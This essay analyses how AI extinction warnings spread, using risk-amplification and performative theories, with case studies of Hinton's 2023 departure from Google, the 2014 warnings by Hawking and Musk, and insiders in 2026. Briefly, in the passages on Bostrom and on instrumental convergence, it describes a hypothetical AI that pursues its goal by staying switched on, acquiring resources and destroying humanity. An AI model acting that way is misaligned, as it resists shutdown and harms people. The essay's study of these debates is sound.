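# How public intellectuals and experts frame and amplify warnings of existential risk from AI

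## Existential risk, experts and the social amplification of risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically diminish its future. No disaster has shown the danger to be real. Most people who know of the idea learned of it from public statements by scientists, philosophers, company executives or laboratory staff, often second-hand through a newspaper, a broadcast or a friend. Researchers had already studied how warnings gain or lose force as they reach the public, in cases such as nuclear power and food scares. Their best-known tool is the social amplification of risk framework, a model from 1988.

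The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover. AI came fourth in his rough ranking of sudden ways for the world to end, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In his example, someone gives a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect, the badly chosen goal of solving a mathematical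 problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

People who use the term often leave out the half of its definition about lost potential. In 2013 Bostrom still wrote of threats to "the entire future of humanity", but other writers more often mean extinction alone, according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A speaker may therefore use the phrase to mean a world where people live on under machines they can never again control, while the audience takes it to mean that everyone dies.

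### The speakers

Four kinds of speaker, including researchers and executives, recur in the debate, and audiences have different reasons to trust each. Researchers study AI or its effects and publish work that other specialists can check. Executives run companies that build or sell AI. They see systems before release and know what their firms intend, but they also have a financial interest in what people believe about the product. A firm may gain by playing down a danger or by making its technology sound formidable.

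A laboratory employee works at an organisation that develops advanced AI models but does not run it. Employees have some of the executive's inside knowledge and may lose their jobs if they share it. A public intellectual addresses a general audience on matters of common concern, often well outside the field in which they first became known. One person can fill several of these roles, at once or in turn. For example, a professor might found a company, leave it and write a popular book.

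### How the framework works

Risk analysts in the 1980s usually measured a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of the harm. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equals the certainty of one death. The public did not treat such risks as equal, because people also cared whether they had chosen the risk, whether they could influence it, how familiar it was and whether it could become catastrophic. Some accidents that experts thought minor set off enormous reactions that conventional analysis had not predicted.

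*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offered a "fledgling conceptual framework" to explain these reactions. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) later said it was meant as an umbrella for social, psychological and cultural work on risk.

The central metaphor, amplification, comes from communications theory. A sender is the person or body that first puts out a message about a risk. A station is any person, outlet or institution that receives the message, changes it and passes it on. Stations include scientists who communicate risk assessments, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and co-workers. Amplification is an increase in the volume, intensity or perceived seriousness of the message as stations pass it on, and attenuation is a decrease in any of these.

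The social amplification of risk starts with an event or a claim that produces a signal, information that people can use to infer something about the danger. Two stages follow, the transfer of information and society's response.

Stations select and reword messages as they pass them on. Each station takes in only a fraction of what reaches it, interprets it, draws conclusions using mental shortcuts and attaches values to them. Kasperson and colleagues distinguished several layers of meaning in a single message. It can contain a fact (a factory emits a certain amount of a pollutant each day), an inference (the emission threatens health), an evaluation (the emission exceeds the permitted level) and a symbol (a phrase like "big business"). Selection can begin as early as the risk assessment. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food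 and groundwater because the public was anxious about both, although the agency knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source of exposure. Politicians and reporters therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

Four attributes of the information matter most at this stage:

- **Volume.** Heavy coverage draws attention to a danger and stirs latent fears, whatever the accuracy of the reports. Repetition by different sources also makes a factual claim more believable, and it can feed on itself in what social scientists call a cascade.
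- **Degree of dispute.** When experts argue in public, people become less sure that anyone understands the hazard. If they already fear it, they are likely to fear it more.
- **Drama.** A vivid headline makes an accident easier to remember and a worse one easier to imagine.
- **Symbolic meaning.** Words carry associations that the sender may not intend, as "nuclear" brings mushroom clouds to mind. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful single way to alter a message.

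The social response to a risk begins when people interpret the information they receive about it. They rely on rules of thumb, their values and cues from the groups they belong to, which may have made the risk part of a political dispute. They also consider what an event suggests about future danger. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody is in control. A place or technology can also become stigmatized, leading people to avoid it.

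People's reactions to a hazard have secondary effects of their own, such as lost sales, protests, new regulation, higher insurance costs and a loss of trust in institutions. People respond to these in turn, and the effects spread from the first victims to a company, then to an industry, and sometimes to unrelated technologies. Attenuation has consequences too. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, well-documented dangers that aroused little public interest, which held back protective measures.

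### A reactor and a cheese

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the whole sequence. The plant released some radioactivity, but according to Kasperson and colleagues, it would probably kill nobody. During the transfer of information, the media gave the accident an enormous amount of coverage, including a report that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow off the reactor's head. The public faced an unfamiliar system that its managers did not seem to control.

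The secondary effects were far greater than the physical harm. The accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Concern may also have spread to chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Some of the reaction affected the physical danger itself, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

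A food scare of the late 1980s shows how ripple effects can reach producers who were not at fault. Switzerland recalled its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered 200 tons of it burned. French makers of the cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption, including that of French Vacherin, then fell by more than 25 per cent.

### When there is no event

Kasperson and colleagues had in mind events that reveal a risk, such as a leak, an accident or the discovery of pollution. Human extinction by AI has no such precedent, and nobody would be left to learn from it if it happened. Bostrom argued that existential risks in general leave no room for trial and error, and that people may take them less seriously than they should simply because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster.

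For AI, the expert's statement is itself the signal of risk. On Twitter between 2007 and 2018, the public positions of experts, not actual disasters, drove the perception of AI as a risk. AI systems do cause accidents, which people can read as signs of worse to come, but someone still has to argue that an accident points to a risk of extinction.

How audiences receive a warning of extinction from AI depends heavily on who gives it. Reporters at a damaged reactor can ask for radiation readings, but someone who doubts a forecast of extinction has to examine the argument or, if they lack the expertise, rely mainly on the word of other experts. Kasperson and colleagues observed that audiences do not separate a message from its source. A statement from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates gets past filters that stop a press release from the nuclear industry, and the source's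 prestige can make up for thin content, at least in the short run.

Their article also contains a partial precedent, a list of events likely to alarm people because of what they seem to reveal. Several are things that insiders say or do. If a regulator or company official resigns "in conscience", the public may conclude that managers are hiding the danger. A scientific dispute over a study suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard. Even an official assurance that a contaminant poses very little risk can backfire, because people take it to mean that the managers do not care. It is easy to think of counterparts in AI, but most of the 1988 examples also involved a measurable substance in the water or the ground.

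Eating less meat is perhaps a closer parallel. In *Amplification without the event*, Duckett, Lorenzo-Arribas and colleagues (2021) studied "flexitarians", who restrict their meat consumption. They described a risk-related behaviour that had extensive media coverage but no single event at its origin, so amplification can start without an accident. The parallel is limited because epidemiologists can compare people who eat a lot of meat with people who eat little, and no such comparison exists for extinction.

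### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a risk amplified seems to assume that it has a correct level and has risen above it. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised this objection in the same journal issue that carried the framework. Busby and Onggo (2012) take it up in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, arguing that it is unreasonable to speak of a true level when experts disagree or knowledge is changing. They add that officials who do so may try to correct the public when the expert assessment is wrong. In *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, a risk researcher describes a practical difficulty. Anyone can count how often the word "Zika" appears on Twitter, but the framework offers no way to decide how many mentions are too many. The researcher also argues that calling a risk amplified discredits the people who worry about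 it.

In the original article, Kasperson and colleagues wrote that risk has meaning only insofar as it concerns how people think about the world, so there is no "true" risk to contrast with a "distorted" one. The technical calculation omits consequences such as lost trust and liability, so a strong public reaction may bring the assessment closer to the full damage.

This is only half convincing. The article starts from the puzzle of risks that experts consider minor and the public does not, and it calls smoking and radon attenuated because public interest falls short of the documented harm. Both judgements rely on the technical assessment as a baseline after all. That matters little for smoking, where the evidence is very good, but no assessment of AI extinction commands general agreement. Hindsight would not necessarily supply one either, if Bostrom is right that a risk exists wherever the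 knowledge available at the time leaves some probability of disaster. The builders of the first atomic bomb had some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom counts this as a real existential risk at the time, although we now know it was physically impossible. The general problem also persists. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, 2025) cites researchers from 1996 to 2023 who have noted the lack of plain criteria for judging whether amplification has taken place.

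*Social risk amplification as an attribution* (Busby and Duckett, 2012) proposes treating amplification as something people accuse each other of. It draws on a study of outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect humans, with focus groups and interviews that included farmers, vets, officials, virologists and mothers of young children. Participants took their own view as the baseline and explained other views as exaggeration or neglect. Some thought the media had sensationalised bird flu, while virologists in particular thought the media had underplayed it out of ignorance. The researchers had expected lay people to correct their first impressions against expert statements, but found no evidence that they did. When Busby and Onggo included this mutual discounting in a computer simulation, the parties' views moved considerably further apart. The dispute over AI often looks similar, with each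 camp accusing the other of alarmism or complacency.

Researchers can also measure amplification by comparing a message with an earlier version of it, without judging the hazard itself. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) did this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each of 15 chains read media articles on its benefits and harms and then talked about it with a second person, who talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people. For each participant, the researchers divided the number of negative statements passed on by the number received, and did the same for positive statements. A ratio above 1 means the person amplified that side of the message, and a ratio below 1 means they attenuated it.

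Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information, of which only three reached the end, all distorted. Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones, so the message became shorter and more negative. Listeners shifted their own view of the risk a little under halfway towards the tone of what they heard. In simulations based on these results, a neutral message could become strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending largely on what the population already believed.

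We cannot infer from fifteen chains of private conversation about a chemical how newspapers or governments treat a warning about AI. But anyone who has both the original warning and later versions of it can make the same comparison, even without knowing how dangerous AI is.

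## The performative view: what intellectuals do when they speak out

Comparing a warning with later versions of it shows how the message changed, but not what the speaker did by giving the warning. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. A couple saying their wedding vows are getting married, and someone who says "I promise" is making a promise. In a passage that Wagner (2015) quotes, Austin held that such words work only if the circumstances are "in some way, or ways, appropriate". Two actors who say the vows in a play, for example, do not marry each other by saying them.

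Austin also separated what people do in saying something from what they bring about by saying it. Adams applies this distinction to how teachers respond to education policy. A scientist who says "I warn you that this machine is dangerous" has given a warning, even if nobody believes it. Whether the warning frightens the audience or leads a government to pass a law depends on other people.

Patrick Baert, a sociologist at the University of Cambridge, extended Austin's idea to everything intellectuals say in public. He set out his positioning theory in *The Existentialist Moment* (2015), his book on the rise of the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, and later developed it with Marcus Morgan. In *A performative framework for the study of intellectuals*, Baert and Morgan (2017) call an intervention performative because it brings something into being. An intervention can be a book, a talk, a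 blog post or a single passage. They argue that even purely scholarly interventions have some effect, and that researchers can often trace the effects of political ones. Researchers who take the performative view therefore study what a public statement does, not whether it is true or what the speaker privately felt.

### Positions, allies and stages

Positioning means giving oneself or others a place in a debate. People do it whenever they speak, even unintentionally, often through contrasts such as left and right, or insider and outsider. Susen (2017) explains in *Reflections on Patrick Baert's The Existentialist Moment* that Baert distinguishes intellectual positioning, which places someone among other thinkers, from taking a political or ethical stand. The two tend to mix. For example, a computer scientist who signs a petition to pause AI research takes a political stand, which may change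 how readers see the scientist's technical papers.

Speakers often signal their own position by describing other people's. In Britain after 1945, Isaiah Berlin, Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper established themselves as liberals through critical readings of Marx. Similarly, researchers who call AI companies reckless present themselves as prudent, and the companies may want to contest that description of them.

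A position also depends on allies and opponents. Baert and Morgan distinguish teams, whose members work together, from wider networks that may include critics. Even hostile critics can help, because they treat the person they attack as someone worth arguing with. According to Baert, a single intervention rarely has the desired effect, so people usually have to repeat a position. He also thinks intellectuals rely less on a team once they are well established.

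Baert and Morgan call the setting in which an intellectual speaks a stage. When a new professor gives an inaugural lecture, the grand hall, the gowns and the introduction by a senior colleague lead the audience to expect something important. They also create what Baert and Morgan call an aura, a physical and mental distance that can make the audience revere the speaker. Audiences tend to trust an intellectual only if that person seems learned, which is why hosts list a guest's achievements.

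Their main example is Sartre's lecture "Existentialism Is a Humanism", given in Paris on 29 October 1945. Catholics had attacked his philosophy as nihilistic, and Communists had called it bourgeois. A cultural club advertised the lecture all over the city and invited journalists, and 400 people crowded into a small hall. Speaking without notes, Sartre answered both groups of critics and argued that human freedom brings enormous responsibility. The theme was timely because France was prosecuting wartime collaborators and the press was discussing responsibility at length.

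Sartre had much less control over what happened next. Reporters praised his eloquence, and the novelist Boris Vian parodied the event in a scene where fans parachute into the hall or sneak in through the sewers. A publisher turned the lecture into a short book, which became a bestseller in many languages. To Sartre's dismay, most readers abroad came to know his ideas through this simplified version. In the social amplification of risk framework, the reporters, the novelist and the publisher were all stations. Baert and Morgan think speakers today have even less control, because people can reuse an article or video on a new platform with new comments.

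### Motives and social origins

Many biographers and sociologists instead try to explain why an intellectual spoke by looking at motives or social origins. Neil Gross, for example, traced the American philosopher Richard Rorty's view of himself as a progressive pragmatist to his parents and upbringing. Baert and Morgan object that Rorty set pragmatism aside for more than two decades, while another school dominated philosophy, and returned to it only once he had a secure senior post. They think biographers often make a career look more consistent than it was, and that evidence about motives is usually thin.

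Class, schooling and rivalry within a profession can account for patterns across many people, but they explain much less about an individual. Baert illustrates this with an example from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, in which social conditions help to explain a country's suicide rate but not why a particular person took their own life.

A study of social origins might explain why some institutions produce more warnings about AI than others, but it could not explain why one engineer resigned while a colleague stayed. A study of motives might explain that, if the engineer had left diaries or private letters. Neither could easily explain why one resignation became world news while a similar one went almost unnoticed. A study of effects is most useful for explaining that difference.

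Baert and Morgan allow researchers to attribute a motive when the evidence supports it. Baert had gone further when writing alone, and recommended "abandoning a vocabulary of intentions for a vocabulary of effects". Susen disagrees, arguing that researchers need to study the purpose behind a statement, the meaning people find in it and its effect. He seems right about warnings, because people react differently to a resignation if they take it for a protest than if they take it for a career move. Their beliefs about the speaker's motive therefore influence the warning's effect.

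The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In their joint introduction, *Key Issues in the Sociology of Intellectuals*, Susen and Baert (2017) describe Baert's approach as paying close attention to the meanings that interventions acquire in context. In *Strategies of Public Intellectual Engagement*, Brahimi, Gonzalez Hernando and colleagues (2020) also try to connect the study of single performances with that of whole careers.

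### Three meanings of "performative"

For Austin, a performative sentence carries out an act, even if the speaker is insincere. Someone who promises to repay a loan without meaning to has still made a promise. Baert's use of "performative" derives from Austin's but is broader, because it also covers a statement's effects, such as the speaker's fame.

Sociologists of expectations call a claim about the future "performative" when it helps to shape that future. Public discussion often blurs what AI can do now with what it might do later. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, an article on AI in humanitarian work, argues that this blurring encourages many kinds of people and organisations to take part in innovation. They bring money and attention, which may make forecasts about AI more likely to come true. Galanos (2022) used historical research and interviews with AI specialists to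 study how imagined futures influence present practical decisions.

Pessimistic forecasts can have such effects too. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, including 13 by AI enthusiasts and 10 by "catastrophists". The researchers treat AI as a mobilising concept, one that people use both to describe a future and to bring it about. They conclude that the way these commentators talk about the future leaves less room for democratic decisions.

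Warnings of extinction do not fully fit this pattern. An investor who predicts a boom may hope to help cause it, while a scientist who predicts a catastrophe normally hopes that people will prevent it. If they do, the forecast will look wrong. But the warning could also backfire by convincing a government that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing to build.

The academic uses of "performative" cover sincere speech as well as insincere. A doctor who sincerely tells a patient to stop smoking performs an act in Austin's sense and takes a position in Baert's. In everyday speech, however, the word means done for show, so a critic who calls an executive's fears performative is accusing the executive of insincerity, and perhaps of marketing.

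### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton was 75 and had worked there part-time for a decade. He was also a professor at the University of Toronto and had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He had helped to popularise backpropagation, a widely used method of training the neural networks behind most current AI.

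Hinton objected to the article the same day. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that the reporter had implied he left to criticise Google, but that he had actually left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had "acted very responsibly".

The account Hinton objected to positioned him as a former employee with a complaint about one company, whereas his own positioned him as a founder of the field who was now free to discuss all of it. Resigning countered the suspicion that he was holding back to protect his employer, and praising Google made it hard to attribute his warning to a grudge. Whether he meant to or not, he also positioned the people who stayed, since readers could wonder what they were leaving unsaid. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that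 the company was committed to a responsible approach and was "innovating boldly".

In his other remarks, Hinton placed himself outside the group that was building AI but did not deny that he had belonged to it. He told the *New York Times* that companies should not scale up the technology further "until they have understood whether they can control it", using a "they" that no longer included him. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reported that part of him regretted his life's work. According to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

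Hinton also said that when people asked him about working on dangerous technology, he used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the US effort to build the atomic bomb, and reply that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". He no longer said this. The comparison gave the public the familiar story of a scientist who comes to fear his own creation. Admissions like these probably made the warning more believable, because they made Hinton look bad.

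Journalists added a label to Hinton's name. Some outlets used "pioneer", as in SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). Others put "godfather" in the headline, including the German broadcaster DW, in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Few readers could judge what Hinton had contributed to backpropagation, but everyone could understand that a "godfather" of AI feared what he had helped to create. The singular also gave him more credit than *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, which described him as one of the "Godfathers of AI".

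His position seems to have mattered more than fame alone. The Associated Press's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) mentioned that the industrialist Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger had all warned about AI, but it described insiders' concerns as "attracting particular attention". This was a reporter's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with positioning theory.

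Hinton's change of position also bears on a dispute between Baert and Susen. Baert argues that intellectuals who radically change position usually lose some credibility, so those who do it tend to be either newcomers or already secure, as Hinton certainly was. Susen replies that a change of position can increase credibility by showing a willingness to revise one's views. Hinton's case supports Susen. He had believed general AI was decades away and then shortened his estimate, and his change of mind became one of the reasons to listen to him.

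In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their foundational work on neural networks. The prize did not endorse Hinton's forecasts, such as his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe. But it gave his warnings about AI more authority, because the Nobel Prize is well known even among people unfamiliar with his research.

Baert distinguishes expert public intellectuals, who speak from specialist knowledge, from authoritative ones, such as Sartre and Bertrand Russell, who could speak on almost any public question without training in it. *Public intellectuals* describes a long decline of the authoritative type, as philosophers became less prominent in public life and social and natural scientists became more so. The Nobel Prize moved Hinton some way towards the authoritative type.

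The prize even changed how journalists describe his departure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that the "godfather of AI" and "a Nobel laureate" left Google in May 2023. The prize came 17 months later, so people who read about the warning now may think it came from someone who was already a laureate.

### Reach, truth and sincerity

The performative view plausibly explains why Hinton's warning reached so many people, but once a warning has spread, a researcher can nearly always find something in the speaker's position that helped. Comparing similar warnings is a better test. Jacob Coxon, a much less eminent researcher, drew more attention than Hinton by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, so reach depends on more than the speaker's standing.

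Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. In 2023 there was no public backlash against AI for Hinton to join, so his warning "had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits". This fits Baert and Morgan's emphasis on setting, but "entirely" is too strong. Hinton also had his reputation, a leading newspaper to break the story, and a public still astonished by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. But Susen and Baert note that large parts of the public in Western countries are increasingly suspicious of experts, so credentials that impress some people may make others trust a speaker less.

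The performative view does not assess whether a warning is true. Hinton's resignation, label and prizes would have drawn as much attention to a mistaken forecast as to a correct one. Baert holds that intellectual positioning depends on explicit arguments, but he is interested in how arguments win people over, and a bad argument can do that too. Anyone deciding whether to believe Hinton also needs to know how far his expertise covers what he is predicting.

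Describing warnings as performances can make frightened people seem to be pretending. In *Derek Robbins' muddle*, a reply to a critical reviewer, Baert says it is wrong to associate positioning with conscious strategising. That is fair as far as it goes, since Hinton could not have left Google without taking up a new position, whatever he felt. But Baert also describes intellectuals as competing for recognition and scarce money, and he prefers to see their statements as part of that struggle rather than as the expression of "some deeper self". Readers who accept this description may suspect a tactic whenever someone gains attention by speaking out.

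If a sincere warning and a calculated one have the same effects, a researcher cannot tell them apart by studying effects alone. The researcher would also need evidence about motives, which Baert wanted to set aside, such as what the speaker gave up by speaking out or whether they had said the same thing in private years earlier.

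## Who raised the alarm and what they were expert in

Hinton is an exception among the people who first made AI extinction a public topic, because he helped build the technology he warns about. Most of the others were physicists, philosophers or entrepreneurs who had earned their reputations in other fields.

### The warnings of 2014

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a database of British newspapers for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". The earliest, from 2007, was about a television series on future technology whose guests included Bostrom. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. The founders listed AI among the four greatest threats to humanity, with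 climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology.

The warnings that reached a mass audience began on 1 May 2014, when the *Independent* ran an article by four scientists to coincide with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek were physicists. Only the fourth, Stuart Russell, had made his career in AI, and he co-wrote the field's leading textbook.

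Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. In August Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he suggested it was probably our "biggest existential threat". On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

The same month, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger, tried to correct how readers understood these warnings. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he explained that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start early because they thought the work would take decades. They feared that a machine would use every available resource to reach its goal and wipe out humanity as a side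 effect, not that it would "wake up" and turn malicious.

Musk and Hawking kept returning to the subject. In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against a military AI arms race, and that December Musk, Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI, a $1 billion non-profit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2017 Musk and 115 other specialists called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Weapons that people use against each other are a different danger from a machine that nobody can control, but the *Guardian*'s article on the 2017 letter also mentioned that Musk considered AI humanity's biggest existential threat. In 2018 newspapers covered a report by 26 experts on malicious uses of AI, another danger that comes from people.

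AI researchers' own views attracted less attention. Krakovna (2015) complained on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, that the media "relentlessly" focused on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. She pointed to a list by the blogger Scott Alexander of prominent AI researchers who had voiced similar fears. Alexander included only senior professors with highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry, and required several strong statements from each. The list shows that some prominent AI researchers were worried, but not how common the worry was, since Alexander was looking for people who had it.

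### What Twitter recorded

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the social amplification of risk framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study when and how the public came to associate AI with risk. They found that the image of AI risk was mostly existential and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed it to "the public positioning of experts" rather than to actual disasters.

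Two mishaps with automated systems in those years did not become the public image of AI risk. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and in August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders to the market.

The dates fit the warnings well, since Musk's remark about our biggest existential threat and Hawking's BBC interview both came in the fourth quarter of 2014. The *Independent* article, the only famous warning co-written by a leading AI researcher, had appeared about six months earlier. Expertise in AI therefore does not seem to have been what drew wide attention to a warning, although the later remarks may have benefited from the article and from Bostrom's book.

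Neri and Cozman also note that secondary effects can be good or neutral as well as harmful. For AI, they mention new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative. They also discuss AI risks unrelated to extinction, such as those from sex robots. Some feminist groups expect these robots to worsen gender discrimination, and some conservative religious groups object to them as hedonism.

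A rise that follows a series of warnings may still have other causes. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that they would need a network analysis, tracing who passed the message to whom, to show how the new perception spread. Without one, nobody can tell whether a person who tweeted about murderous machines in 2015 had heard Hawking, seen a film or copied a friend. *Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Neri and Cordeiro, 2021) gives films a larger role. It covers a longer history, from early robot stories to experts' TED talks, and describes comics, television and cinema converging with public lectures, so Hawking's audience already had an idea of what a dangerous computer would be like.

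Tweets are also a poor guide to what the wider public thought. Many people never used Twitter, and those who tweeted about AI were presumably more interested in it than most. Someone who shares a headline about the end of humanity may believe it, doubt it or find it funny. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared tweets about AI by ordinary users and experts. They found both groups positive about AI and optimistic about its progress, though the experts were more negative than the ordinary users. So even if extinction dominated the tweets about AI's dangers, most tweets about AI could still have been positive.

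Newspaper coverage also suggests a different date. Before narrowing the search to British papers, Nerlich searched all English-language news and found over 2,000 articles since 2005, with a marked increase only from about 2017. The search terms may explain part of the discrepancy, because an article that quoted Musk on an "existential threat" would not match "existential risk". Still, Twitter alone is not enough evidence to date the public's alarm to the end of 2014.

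### Expanding experts

Neri and Cozman call the people who influenced opinion "experts". Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls them "expanding experts", people who use authority earned in one field to speak on another. Galanos accepts that the scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs who warned about AI were experts in their own fields, but considers their knowledge of AI questionable.

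Galanos's evidence is a chronology of press statements and of policy documents from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, covering 2014 to 2018. Galanos argues that the statements together systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat, that their influence is traceable in the policy documents, and that AI experts were largely absent from these debates. Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts in policymaking, and calls for research into the connections between the prestigious commentators and into the origins and purposes of the new institutes that study future risks.

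A chronology can show that a concern appeared in a government document after celebrities had voiced it. Showing influence also requires some reason to think that officials would not have raised the concern anyway. A mention in a policy document also does not mean that the warning changed a decision.

Some experts did give warnings, so it is too strong to claim that they were absent from the warnings themselves. Russell co-signed the first famous one. In January 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told the *Guardian* that even "dumb-smart" programs could become an existential risk if used on a large enough scale, and compared them to Ebola and HIV, which do great damage without any intelligence. Nerlich describes his as a lone voice, and it attracted far less attention than Hawking's.

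In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos objected more bluntly that Hawking and Musk had popularised doomsday scenarios despite "little to no AI programming knowledge". The talk also shows why it is hard to say who counts as an AI expert. Researchers in symbolic AI, who write explicit rules for a computer to follow, remembered the "AI winters", periods when funding dried up after inflated promises. Many of them criticised talk of existential risk and dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. Specialists in neural networks had avoided the label "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic expectations. They took it up again once their methods began to succeed, and Galanos regards Hinton's return to the label as an important step. Who the field considered an expert thus changed between Hawking's warning and Hinton's.

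Programming knowledge is an odd test. A person can write excellent software without having thought about whether a government could shut down a dangerous system, and an argument about control is no weaker because a cosmologist makes it.

### Which expertise bears on extinction

A forecast that AI will kill everyone combines several judgements. Two of them are how capable AI systems will become and whether their developers will be able to control them, and a machine-learning researcher knows more about both than a physicist. But whether an uncontrolled system could kill eight billion people also depends on viruses, weapons and food supplies, and whether people would notice the danger in time and act on it depends on how companies and governments behave. Nobody is an expert in all of this. Russell's knowledge covers much more of it than Hawking's did, but Russell is not a virologist or a political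 scientist.

Estimating the probability of the outcome takes yet another skill. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that AI scientists were good at building practical systems but were "not experts at long-term forecasting", and that their record of predicting AI progress was mixed at best. Statistical models and trend analyses tended to beat expert opinion in a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts. Muehlhauser doubted that such methods would work well for human-level AI, because it would also depend on breakthroughs in algorithms that hardware trends cannot predict. Extinction is even harder to forecast because there is no series of past cases to extrapolate from.

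Many AI researchers have also not studied the arguments for the danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. This idea is central to the case that Muehlhauser and Bostrom make. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Either way, researchers with strong technical credentials may dismiss the risk without knowing the arguments for it. Still, 78 per cent of Field's sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

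A philosopher like Bostrom may have an advantage because readers can check many steps of an argument without knowing how to train a neural network. Where the argument relies on facts about current systems, though, the philosopher depends on the people who build them.

### Insiders

Current and former AI company researchers have become much more prominent in raising the alarm since 2023. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a large AI model. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

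Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, argued that month that people should listen to insiders because they see new models months before the public does. This is an advantage when systems improve quickly, because an outsider testing the latest public model may be assessing one the laboratory already considers old. At the end of September, OpenAI said it was holding back a model more powerful than the one it had just released, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

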